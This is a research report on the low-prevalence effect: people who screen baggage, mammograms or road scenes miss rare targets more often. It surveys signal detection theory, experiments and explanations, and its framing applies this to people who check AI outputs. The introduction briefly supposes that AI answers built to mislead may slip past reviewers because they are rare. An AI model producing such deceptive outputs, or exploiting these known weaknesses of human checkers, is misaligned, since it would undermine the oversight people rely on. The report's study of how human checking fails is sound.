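# Missing Rare Targets: Evidence from Baggage Screening and Radiology, and What It Implies for Checking AI Outputs

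## How misses are counted when the target is rare

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, and radiologists search mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for cancers. Nearly all of these images contain no target. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare than when the same targets are common, which they call the low-prevalence effect. The effect may also matter for people who check the outputs of AI systems, where answers built to mislead may be very rare.

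To tell whether an inspector is as likely to find a flaw when one case in a hundred has one as when half do, we have to decide what to count. The obvious measure, the share of cases the inspector gets right, is nearly useless.

Prevalence is the share of inspected cases that contain a target. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives a figure of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, or 0.3–0.4%, compared with the usual 50% in laboratory search experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Prevalence varies with the programme and the people it screens. In the Australian state of New South Wales, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*,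 readers found 6.11 cancers per 1,000 digital screens. The rate was 8.94 per 1,000 among women on their first screen and 5.65 among women who had been screened before. These rates count only the cancers that screening found, so the true prevalence, which includes those that readers missed, must be somewhat higher.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A yes/no inspection can end in four ways.

| | Searcher flags the case | Searcher passes the case |
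|---|---|---|
| Target present | Hit | Miss |
| Target absent | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases with a target. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without one. Each rate has its own denominator, so a change in the mix of cases does not by itself change either rate.

Overall accuracy can be misleading when targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, 100 of 10,000 cases contain a target. An inspector who passes everything without looking is right 9,900 times, an accuracy of 99%. An inspector who finds 84 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 16% of the clear cases has an accuracy of only 84%. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, call the percentage of correct decisions "not a very useful goal" because it ignores the balance between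 correctly flagging targets and correctly passing clear cases.

The raw number of misses is misleading in a different way, because it can fall while the miss rate rises. If half of 10,000 cases contain a target and an inspector misses 16% of the targets, 800 get through. If only 1% of the cases contain a target and the inspector misses half of them, 50 get through.

Rarity also makes the miss rate hard to measure. A thousand cases at 1% prevalence contain ten targets, so each miss changes the rate by ten percentage points. Wolfe notes that an experiment therefore needs many trials to collect even a handful with a target, and that a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but not in an afternoon. Outside the laboratory, someone usually discovers a false alarm soon, by opening the bag or taking the biopsy, but a patient with a missed cancer, as Wolfe points out, may leave the clinic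 and never return to the person keeping count. Swets and colleagues add that doctors often need years of follow-up without symptoms to establish that a patient was truly clear.

"Sensitivity" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In medicine it means the hit rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate, while "specificity" means the rate of correct rejections. Psychologists use "sensitivity" to mean how well a person can tell target cases from clear ones, regardless of how readily that person flags cases. The rest of this report uses the psychologists' meaning.

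### Separating ability from readiness to flag

Two inspectors can have the same miss rate for different reasons. One may be unable to tell a bag with a knife from a bag with an umbrella, while the other may see the difference well enough but flag a bag only when nearly certain. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists then adopted, provides a way to distinguish these two causes.

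The theory starts from the fact that evidence is ambiguous. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with pressure in the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their made-up figures, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Anyone who must answer yes or no has to pick a cut-off, say 30, and accept errors on both sides of it. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, extends the idea to judgments made without a measuring instrument. A person on a foggy street hears something like footsteps and sees a vague outline. In the theory, these cues add up to a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there.

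In the standard version that number follows a bell curve for clear cases and another bell curve, of the same width but further to the right, for target cases. Two quantities then describe the searcher:

- Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the searcher can only guess.
- The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence the searcher demands before flagging a case. Here it is measured in standard deviations above the mean of the clear cases.

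Misses are the part of the target curve that lies below the criterion, and false alarms are the part of the clear curve that lies above it. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point:

miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

The equations can also be used in reverse, to calculate the two hidden quantities from observed rates. In one of Landy's examples, an observer gets 47 hits in 60 target trials and 21 false alarms in 60 clear ones. The false alarm rate of 35% places the criterion 0.385 standard deviations above the mean of the clear cases. The hit rate of 78.3% places the mean of the target cases another 0.784 above the criterion, so d′ is about 1.17. The method fails when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because the corresponding point on the bell curve is infinitely far out. This can easily happen with rare targets, since someone shown only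 ten may find them all. Researchers then add half a trial to the cells of the table.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that, if ability stays fixed, moving the criterion to reduce misses increases false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every criterion produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. A strict searcher is near the lower left of the curve, where both rates are low, and a lenient one is near the upper right. A greater d′ bends the curve towards the upper left of the plot, where the hit rate is high and the false alarm rate is low.

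Swets and colleagues give two illustrative settings for a radiologist reading mammograms. The strict setting yields 80% hits and 20% false alarms, and the lenient one yields 95% and 50%. Their d′ values are 1.68 and 1.65, so the radiologist's ability is nearly the same in both, but the readiness to flag differs. Whether the lenient setting is worth using depends heavily on prevalence. Among 10,000 women at 0.3% prevalence, there are 30 cancers. Switching from the strict to the lenient setting finds four or five more cancers and wrongly flags about 3,000 more women.

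The area under the ROC curve summarizes ability in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. If a radiologist sees pairs of mammograms, one with a cancer and one without, the area equals the proportion of pairs in which the radiologist correctly picks the one with the cancer. For d′ = 2 it is 0.92. Because the area covers every possible criterion, it doesn't show which one a searcher is using on the job. A radiologist with an area of 0.92 may be missing one cancer in six or nine in ten, depending on the criterion.

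### The ideal criterion when targets are rare

In 1954, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out where to set the criterion for an observer who knows the prevalence and has assigned a value to each of the four outcomes. If a case holds a target, flagging it earns the value of a hit and avoids the loss from a miss. If the case is clear, passing it earns the value of a correct rejection and avoids the loss from a false alarm. The observer should flag the case when the first gain, multiplied by the probability of a target given the evidence, exceeds the second gain, multiplied by the probability that the case is clear given the same evidence.

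Those probabilities depend on the evidence and on the prevalence, p. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio: how many times as likely this evidence would be from a target case as from a clear one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case holds a target are the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p). The observer should therefore flag whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a value called β:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(cost of false alarm + value of correct rejection)/(cost of miss + value of hit)]

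For two bell curves of equal width this corresponds to a criterion at

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

above the mean of the clear cases. When β is 1 its logarithm is zero, and the criterion sits at d′/2, the midpoint between the two curves. (Some authors measure from that midpoint instead, so that a neutral criterion is 0 and a strict one positive.)

With all costs and values equal, β is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1% prevalence. If an image is 50 times as likely to come from a bag with a weapon as from a harmless one, the bag is still about twice as likely to be harmless at 1% prevalence. An observer whose only aim is to be right as often as possible should therefore pass it.

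The table gives the results for an observer with d′ = 2. The weight of a miss is the harm of a miss plus the benefit of a hit, divided by the harm of a false alarm plus the benefit of a correct rejection.

| Prevalence | Weight of a miss | Ideal criterion | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 90.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.3% | 1 | 3.90 | 97.1% | 0.005% |
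| 1% | 10 | 2.15 | 55.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The observer's eyesight, the images and the targets are the same in every row. Only the prevalence changes between the first row and the second, and the ideal observer's miss rate rises from about one in six to nine in ten. In 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, this observer finds about 10 of the 100 targets and raises about 5 false alarms, for 95 errors in all. Passing every case without looking would produce 100 errors, only five more. An observer who kept the criterion at the midpoint would find 84 targets but raise about 1,570 false alarms, making far more errors in total.

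Prevalence shifts the ideal criterion less when discrimination is better, because the formula divides ln β by d′. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) shows that the ideal shift away from the midpoint is extreme when d′ is very small and shrinks towards zero as d′ grows. At 1% prevalence and equal weights, an ideal observer with d′ = 3 would miss 51% of targets, and one with d′ = 4 about 20%. A clearer image therefore helps both by separating the cases better and by giving the searcher less reason to be strict.

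None of this makes a 90% miss rate acceptable at an airport. Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a strategy is optimal only for a stated goal, and hardly anybody looking for bombs or tumours would choose the goal in the table's second row, which counts every error equally. Landy observes that for a baggage screener, a false alarm means a closer search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss can mean an attempt to blow up the plane. Screeners and radiologists therefore have a reason to set a low criterion, because the stakes are high, and a reason to set a high one, because targets are rare. The last row of the table shows that these cancel when a miss weighs (1 − p)/p times as much as a false alarm, which is 99 times at 1% prevalence and about 332 times at 0.3%. Even then, only about one flag in twenty would be a real target.

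A rise in misses can therefore be a rational response to the payoffs an inspector is given, even though the employer, passengers and patients do not want it. An inspector told only to get as many cases right as possible can miss nine targets in ten and still be following the instruction. Changing the penalty for a miss might help, but urging the inspector to look harder would not address the problem.

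The 90% figure is a benchmark, not a forecast of what people do. According to Landy, when prevalences or payoffs are lopsided, observers typically move their criterion in the right direction but less far than the formula prescribes. One proposed reason is that people work with distorted probabilities, and another is that the noise in their evidence does not follow a bell curve. The second possibility matters here because a criterion of 3.3 lies far out in the tail, where the predicted rates depend heavily on the curve's exact shape.

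### The decision to stop looking

Signal detection theory in this simple form assumes that the searcher has examined the case and summed up the evidence in a single number. But a screener can't take in a packed suitcase at a glance, so they look at one object after another and at some point give up and pass the bag. Describing this kind of search requires a second quantity, the quitting threshold, which is how much searching a person does before declaring a case clear.

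Wolfe and Van Wert's multiple-decision model, which *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* explains for newcomers, treats a search as a series of yes/no decisions. The searcher decides whether each object is the target, using a criterion of the kind described above. If no object passes, the search continues until it reaches the quitting threshold, and the searcher then answers "absent". In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) describe lowering this threshold as answering "absent" after looking at fewer items. They also note that a quitting threshold does not directly apply to someone watching a continuously changing display, because there are no separate cases to finish.

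*Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes how stopping a search sooner saves time but increases the risk of quitting before reaching the target. In many models of search, people adjust their threshold for quitting by learning when they have missed something. But Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) note in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* that real searches often cannot provide that feedback, so searchers may know only about the targets they found.

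A searcher who quits too early can look like one who has become stricter. Suppose the observer with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion, who recognises 84% of the targets examined, starts leaving a quarter of each bag unexamined. The miss rate rises from 16% to 37%, though the observer demands no more evidence than before. If false alarms also fall by a quarter, from 16% to 12%, the standard equations will give a d′ of about 1.5 and a strict criterion. Both changes would result from stopping early, but an analyst could not tell that from the hit and false alarm counts alone. Separating the explanations requires further evidence, such as how long people search before they answer "absent" and whether their eyes ever landed on the target they missed.

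## The low-prevalence effect in the laboratory

Airport screeners, radiologists and students in a psychology laboratory differ not only in how often they encounter a target, but also in their training, the images they look at and the consequences of their mistakes. So to isolate the low-prevalence effect, an experimenter has to keep the targets and displays the same and change only the share of displays that contain a target.

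### Tools, weapons and letters

Current research on the effect began with an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their participants looked for tools in displays of up to 18 semi-transparent everyday objects scattered over a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They also answered "absent" faster at the lower prevalence, so they gave up on each display sooner.

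Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) then used a task closer to airport screening in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Participants searched simulated X-ray images of baggage for guns and knives. They missed 20% of the weapons at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2% prevalence. This search was harder than the one for tools even when targets were common, but rarity again greatly increased misses. The researchers tried several remedies, mostly without success. Miss rates this high are not unusual among untrained people, who can miss 40% of targets or more when the prevalence is 10% or below, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

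The low-prevalence effect also occurs in very simple displays, as Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008) showed in *Why do we miss rare targets?*. In one task, participants looked for a letter T among Ls, which requires checking the letters more or less one by one. In another, the target differed from everything around it in a single obvious feature, so it stood out immediately and hardly any searching was needed. People missed more targets at low prevalence in both tasks. Making them wait before they could answer removed the effect in the easy task but not in the search for a T, so the extra misses may have different causes in different searches.

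Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one near 50%. On average, people's criterion was stricter at the lower prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The average change in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The true criterion shift is probably somewhat smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers do not publish weak results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. The shift also varies widely between tasks, and Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a shift anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5 standard deviations.

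Most of the low-prevalence conditions in these publications had targets in 2% to 5% of displays. Few had rates below 1%, which are typical of cancer screening and baggage checks, because collecting enough targets at such rates takes far more displays than fit into a laboratory session.

### Rare kinds of target

A smartphone game, Airport Scanner, got round this problem. Its players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for forbidden items, from water bottles and scissors to guns and dynamite. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used millions of trials from the game to compare how often players spotted each kind of item with how often it appeared. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary of the work by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), the game had supplied about 200 million trials.

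Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Across all the items, detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, and this relation accounted for about 92% of the variation between items (adjusted R² = 0.92). In a logarithmic relation, detection falls by as many percentage points when frequency drops from 1% to 0.1% as when it drops from 10% to 1%. Within the game's range of frequencies, then, the decline in detection did not level off as items became rarer.

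This differs from the experiment defined above because the rare and common items were different objects. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, and a game designer might well make the hardest items the rarest. Players also had less practice with them. The close fit to frequency makes it unlikely that difficulty explains everything, but rarity alone may not explain the 73%.

The game also shows why the rarity of one kind of target matters separately from the rarity of targets in general. If half of all bags contain one of 78 equally common forbidden items, any particular item appears in only 0.64% of bags. Mammography follows the same pattern at much lower rates. Mitroff and Biggs put the share of mammograms with a cancer at about 0.5%, but architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

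A searcher can have a low overall miss rate and still miss most targets of a rare kind. If 990 of 1,000 targets are common kinds and ten are very rare, then at the miss rates from the game, the searcher misses about 79 of the common targets and seven of the rare ones. The overall miss rate is 8.7%, barely higher than the 8% for common targets alone.

Experiments that mix a common target and a rare one in the same task provide more controlled evidence. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) had people watch a changing display for two target features that appeared at different rates. People missed the rarer one more often and responded to it more slowly when they noticed it. Earlier experiments with ordinary search displays had found the same. In this design the searcher is equally tired and motivated for both targets, so a general loss of effort cannot explain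 why people miss the rare one more often.

### Road hazards seen for a third of a second

Drivers often cannot choose how long to look, as people could in the experiments with tools and weapons. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) showed people 333-millisecond clips from dashboard cameras. In some of the original recordings, the driver braked or swerved about half a second later to avoid a car, a pedestrian or an animal. The clips ended just before the driver reacted, so that the reaction could not give the hazard away. After each clip, participants reported whether it had contained a hazard, and the screen then displayed "correct" or "incorrect".

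Sixteen licensed drivers did the task twice, on different days. In one session 220 of 440 clips contained a hazard, and in the other 20 of 500 did. Further experiments with new participants changed the feedback, let people correct an answer they had given by mistake, or lowered the prevalence.

| Experiment | Prevalences compared | Miss rate at the higher prevalence | Miss rate at the lower prevalence |
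|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 50% and 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback on individual clips | 50% and 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback only after a miss | 50% and 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Full feedback, with a chance to correct the answer | 50% and 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Full feedback, rarer hazards | 10% and 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

With full feedback, the drivers' miss rate was more than twice as high at 4% prevalence as at 50%. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and d′ hardly changed (2.31 at 50% and 2.53 at 4%, a difference that could be chance). They could tell hazards from ordinary traffic about equally well at both prevalences, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a hazard when hazards were rare. Every clip vanished after a third of a second, so they could not have saved time by looking away sooner.

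Participants' overall accuracy, calculated from the rates above, was about 87% in the session with many hazards and about 97% in the session with few. The screen showed them their percentage of correct answers every 60 trials, so they would have had little reason to think anything was wrong.

In signal detection theory, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.53 who counts all errors equally would, at 4% prevalence, set the criterion 1.26 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves and miss about 50% of targets. The drivers' criterion was at 0.99, so they had shifted in the same direction as the ideal observer, but not as far. Landy reports the same pattern in observers generally.

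Someone who has seen only 20 hazards has had less practice than someone who has seen 220, but this doesn't seem to explain the higher miss rate at low prevalence. Kosovicheva and colleagues looked at just the first 40 clips of the 50% session, which contained about 20 hazards. The miss rate in those clips was 18.9%, almost the same as for the whole session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made a similar check on their own data in 2005, with a similar result.

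In the experiment with the rarest hazards, half of the 32 participants first read a warning that people often fail to notice rare events, which ended with "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". The warning made no detectable difference. But each participant saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so every miss changed that person's miss rate by 20 percentage points, and a modest benefit could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

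Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that watching clips is more passive than driving and that nobody gets hurt if a participant misses a hazard. The experiment still shows that the effect does not depend on still images or on long searches through clutter. The effect also appeared with targets as varied as deer and braking lorries, although one might expect such variety to keep people alert.

### How the effect differs from the vigilance decrement

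Psychologists had been studying missed signals since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that ticked steadily but occasionally made a double tick. In such tasks, people detect fewer signals as time passes, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The signals are brief, so someone whose attention has drifted gets no second chance to see them. Wolfe notes that a bag or mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the person moves on to the next one.

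Experimenters measure a vigilance decrement by keeping the rate of signals constant and comparing performance at the beginning and end of a session. They measure the low-prevalence effect by comparing performance at two prevalences over similar stretches of work. A person could in principle show either effect without the other, though a screener at the end of a long shift may well suffer from both.

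The low-prevalence effect is easy to confuse with a vigilance problem because vigilance researchers also found, in the 1960s, that people detected a smaller share of signals when signals were rarer. People may plausibly miss rare targets because a session in which almost nothing happens is more boring and their attention wanders. If so, the low-prevalence effect would just be a vigilance problem that sets in faster when targets are rare.

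Chan and Chan tested this idea. Their participants watched 35 discs that slowly changed colour and had to press a key whenever one turned green, which it did for two seconds. Each 15-minute session contained either 60 targets or ten. When there were only ten, people missed a larger share of them and responded more slowly to those they noticed. In a later experiment, Chan and Chan measured vigilance separately by having participants detect flashes. Vigilance was no lower when targets were rare, but people still missed a larger share of them.

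The road experiments support the same conclusion. Participants could take a break every 60 trials, and each session took only about half an hour. Kosovicheva and colleagues add that telling people to try harder helps in some vigilance tasks, whereas their own warning about rare hazards had no measurable effect. This last argument is the weakest of the three because each person saw so few hazards.

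### When people flag more as targets become rarer

In some experiments, rarity has the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that when clear cases become scarce, people often widen their idea of what counts as a case and flag things they would previously have passed.

Their simplest experiment used coloured dots on a scale from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the participant decided whether it was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the scale. This share stayed the same for one group through all 1,000 dots, while for the other it fell in steps until it reached 6% after dot 350. By the end, the second group called dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start, while the first group's judgments had not changed. The shift affected dots near the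 middle of the scale, where the answer was debatable.

The researchers then tried to make the effect go away:

- They told participants outright that blue dots would become less common.
- They asked participants to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some of them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent.
- They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% in a single step.

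People still widened their idea of blue in every version, though the bonus reduced the shift. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, people narrowed their idea of blue.

Another experiment used 60 computer-generated faces instead of dots. The faces ranged from not very threatening to very threatening, according to earlier ratings. Forty-eight students judged 800 faces each. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to call some milder faces threatening.

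The third kind of material tested reading and judgment, not perception. Eighty-four students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for scientific studies. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, such as one to have participants lick frozen human faeces. For half the students, this share then fell to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as giving people a plant that causes itching after telling them it is a remedy for itching. The other students, who continued to see many unethical proposals, did not become stricter.

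In signal detection terms, people in these experiments lowered their criterion as cases became rare, whereas people searching for tools, weapons or hazards raised it. The comparison is not exact. A bag either contains a gun or doesn't, but nobody can say for certain whether a bluish-purple dot is "really" blue or an odd proposal is "really" unethical, so Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or a criterion.

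### Whether feedback decides the direction

Unlike the road experiment with full feedback, the experiments with dots, faces and proposals also didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that this was the difference that mattered. They showed people the same sort of blue and purple dots twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the scale, but only 10% of the next 400 did.

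When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback, which is the low-prevalence effect, and more dots blue if they did not. Results were similar for shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, except that people who did the version with feedback first kept their strict standard in the version without feedback and did not widen the category.

Lyu and colleagues propose that people can monitor both their answers and their errors, and that the two have opposite effects on how often they say "target". At 50% prevalence, the observer from the previous section, with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, says "target" in half of all cases, and half of the errors are false alarms. At 10% prevalence, with the same criterion, the observer says "target" in only 23% of cases, and nine errors in ten are false alarms. An observer who knows only their own answers may feel that they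 are saying "target" too rarely and begin to say it more often, whereas one who is told about each error will notice all the false alarms and begin to say it less often.

Cox (2026) examined the question in visual search in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, presented to the Vision Sciences Society in May 2026. Participants looked for a T among Ls in blocks with 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 people who received feedback after every display missed more targets at 20% and spent less time on displays without a target. A separate group of 98 people, who received no feedback, showed no reliable change in miss rate or search times but raised more false alarms at 20%.

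Cox interprets the extra false alarms as the same widening that Levari and colleagues found. This is reasonable but goes a little beyond the data. If people had simply become more willing to say "target", they should also have missed fewer targets, but misses did not reliably fall. A prevalence of 20% is also far from rare, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen without feedback at 1% or below.

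Other evidence supports the part of the claim about misses. In the road experiment without feedback on individual clips, the miss rate rose by only three percentage points at low prevalence, which could be chance. Caruso and colleagues report that in later experiments on road hazards and on labelling blood cells, the low-prevalence effect also appeared with feedback and disappeared without it. Across the publications they pooled, criterion shifts were about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with none, though the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9.

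The evidence that the low-prevalence effect reverses without feedback is weaker. It reverses fairly reliably when people sort ambiguous items one at a time, but in search tasks, removing feedback has more often eliminated the effect than reversed it. Feedback therefore seems to have a large influence on whether rarity raises the miss rate, but the task matters too.

Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with feedback on every trial may exaggerate the effect for workplaces where people seldom learn how they did. But most workplaces provide some feedback, since false alarms usually come to light even where misses do not. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that drivers get similar feedback, because they often realise that they need not have braked, and that this may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. In their own experiment with partial feedback, they instead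 told participants only about misses. Those participants missed 26% of the rare hazards, compared with 40% among participants who received feedback on every answer.

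## Competing explanations of why rare targets are missed

A screener who passes a bag with a gun in it may have stopped searching before looking at the gun, or may have looked at it and mistaken it for something harmless. The screener may also have pressed the wrong key out of habit, or been thinking about something else. Rarity could make any of these failures more common.

### Hasty key presses

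Someone who has answered "absent" to dozens of displays in a row gets faster at giving that answer, and may press the "absent" key just as they begin to notice a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many misses of rare targets are slips of this kind. If so, people in those cases have seen the target and should be able to correct their answer if given the chance.

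Twenty people looked for tools in displays of 3 to 18 objects, such as toys, birds and clothes. Each person saw 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Ten of them could press an extra key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the miss rates.

| Prevalence | Group without the extra key | Group with the extra key, before corrections | Group with the extra key, after corrections |
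|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, but the group with an extra key for correcting answers fixed nearly two-thirds of its misses at 2% prevalence. People used the key almost only for misses. Those without it also seem to have noticed some of their mistakes, because they answered 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare target than just before.

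Nobody in this experiment received feedback, yet rarity still tripled the miss rate in the group without the extra key. This is possibly because people saw an on-screen notice before each set of 200 displays about whether targets would be frequent or rare, so they could expect few targets without learning it from their results.

Fleck and Mitroff's data are too limited to support their conclusion that prevalence does not affect misses when people can correct their answers. Even after corrections, the miss rate was two and a half times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw only 20 targets at the lowest prevalence.

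Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They gave people the same chance to correct their answers in harder searches of simulated baggage, and many of the misses remained. Most of the effect also remained in the road hazard experiments when drivers could correct their answers.

If people miss rare targets mainly because they rush, slowing them down should reduce misses. In their 2007 baggage study, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. People then took longer to answer "absent" but were no more accurate. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that watching the clock may have distracted people from the search, or that people may have started searching later to avoid a ticket. People may also have decided as quickly as before and then waited to press the key, in which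 case they took longer to answer without searching for longer.

Slips probably account for more of the misses in some tasks than in others. If people miss obvious targets mostly through slips and hard ones for other reasons, that would explain why the forced wait in the experiments by Rich, Kunar and colleagues removed the effect only for targets that stood out. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that slips explain misses in radiology. They put the usual time for reading an X-ray at 30 to 90 seconds, while their participants answered in under three seconds on average.

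### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

In the multiple-decision model, a searcher can miss a target either by stopping before examining it or by examining it and rejecting it. Let q be the probability that the searcher examines the target before stopping, and h the probability that the searcher then recognises it. The miss rate is

1 − qh

An earlier quitting threshold lowers q, and a stricter criterion lowers h. In a made-up example, a searcher with q = 0.95 and h = 0.90 misses 14.5% of targets. If rarity lowers q to 0.75, the miss rate rises to 32.5%. If it lowers h to 0.75 instead, the miss rate rises to about 29%. If it lowers both to 0.75, the miss rate rises to about 44%.

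A simpler theory is that people trade accuracy for speed. They rush whichever answer they give most often and make careless mistakes. When targets are rare, that answer is "absent", so the mistakes are misses.

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) tested this theory by making targets extremely common. In the first experiment, 98% of the simulated bags contained a weapon, so "present" became the routine answer. If people simply rush the routine answer, they should have answered "present" faster and raised more false alarms. They did raise more false alarms, but they answered "present" no faster and took much longer to answer "absent".

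The multiple-decision model can explain both results. When nearly every bag contains a weapon, people need less evidence to call an object a weapon, which produces false alarms. They are also reluctant to give up searching a bag, so their rare "absent" answers are slow.

In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually lowered prevalence from 100% to zero over 500 bags. People's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not. A model in which prevalence affects only one overall criterion would not explain the change in "absent" response times.

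Caruso and colleagues provide further evidence that people adjust their criterion to the prevalence. Across the experiments they pooled, the criterion shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each additional percentage point of difference between the two prevalences being compared. People therefore seem to respond to how rare targets are, instead of switching to a different way of searching once prevalence falls below some level.

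The pooled results also suggest that early stopping is not the main cause. Leaving part of each bag unexamined lowers the calculated d′, so if early stopping caused most misses of rare targets, d′ should drop at low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop. This argument makes the standard assumption that the two bell curves have equal width. If they don't, the calculated d′ can change with the criterion, which could hide a real drop.

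One objection to the model is that people who find nothing sometimes guess instead of answering "absent" by default. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or, if they had not seen one, press a button to report that it was there anyway. They used the button more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common. Some false alarms at high prevalence may therefore come from people who have found nothing but know that most displays contain a target. At low prevalence, the same reasoning would lead an unsure person to guess "absent". Part of the measured criterion shift may therefore reflect guesses made after the search rather than a stricter standard for each object.

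The model also needs an account of how people decide when to stop searching. Chun and Wolfe (1996) proposed that people search a little less after each correct "absent" answer and much more after a miss. Suppose each correct "absent" shortens the next search by one step and each miss they learn about lengthens it by ten. At 50% prevalence, these changes balance when people miss one target in ten. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 displays without a target for every display with one, so searches would keep getting shorter even if people missed every target. Something else must keep searches from shrinking to nothing, but the example shows how a sensible way of learning from mistakes can fail when targets are rare.

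People also learn from how long successful searches take. In their 2022 experiments, Becker and colleagues controlled how soon people found targets by tracking their eyes and secretly inserting a target into the display part-way through a search. When people usually found targets early, they looked at fewer objects before answering "absent". In one condition they answered more than three seconds, or about 25%, sooner than people who searched ordinary displays. Quick finds can therefore teach people to stop searching before they find targets that take longer to spot.

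### Evidence from eye movements

Eye tracking can roughly separate the two ways of missing a target in this model. A searcher whose eyes never landed on a missed target probably did not examine it, while one whose eyes did land on it either failed to recognise it or rejected it.

The eye-tracking studies seem at first to contradict each other. In a 2016 study by Peltier and Becker, as reported by Becker and colleagues, targets had 10% prevalence, and people had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. But in a 2015 experiment by Godwin and colleagues, people had looked at most of the rare targets they missed.

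The difference probably comes from how the experimenters made the targets rare. Participants in the 2015 experiment searched for two targets at once, one present in 45% of displays and the other in 5%. Half of all displays contained a target, so people had little reason to give up early. When only 10% of displays contain a target, people usually find nothing however long they search, so they tend to stop sooner and leave more targets unseen.

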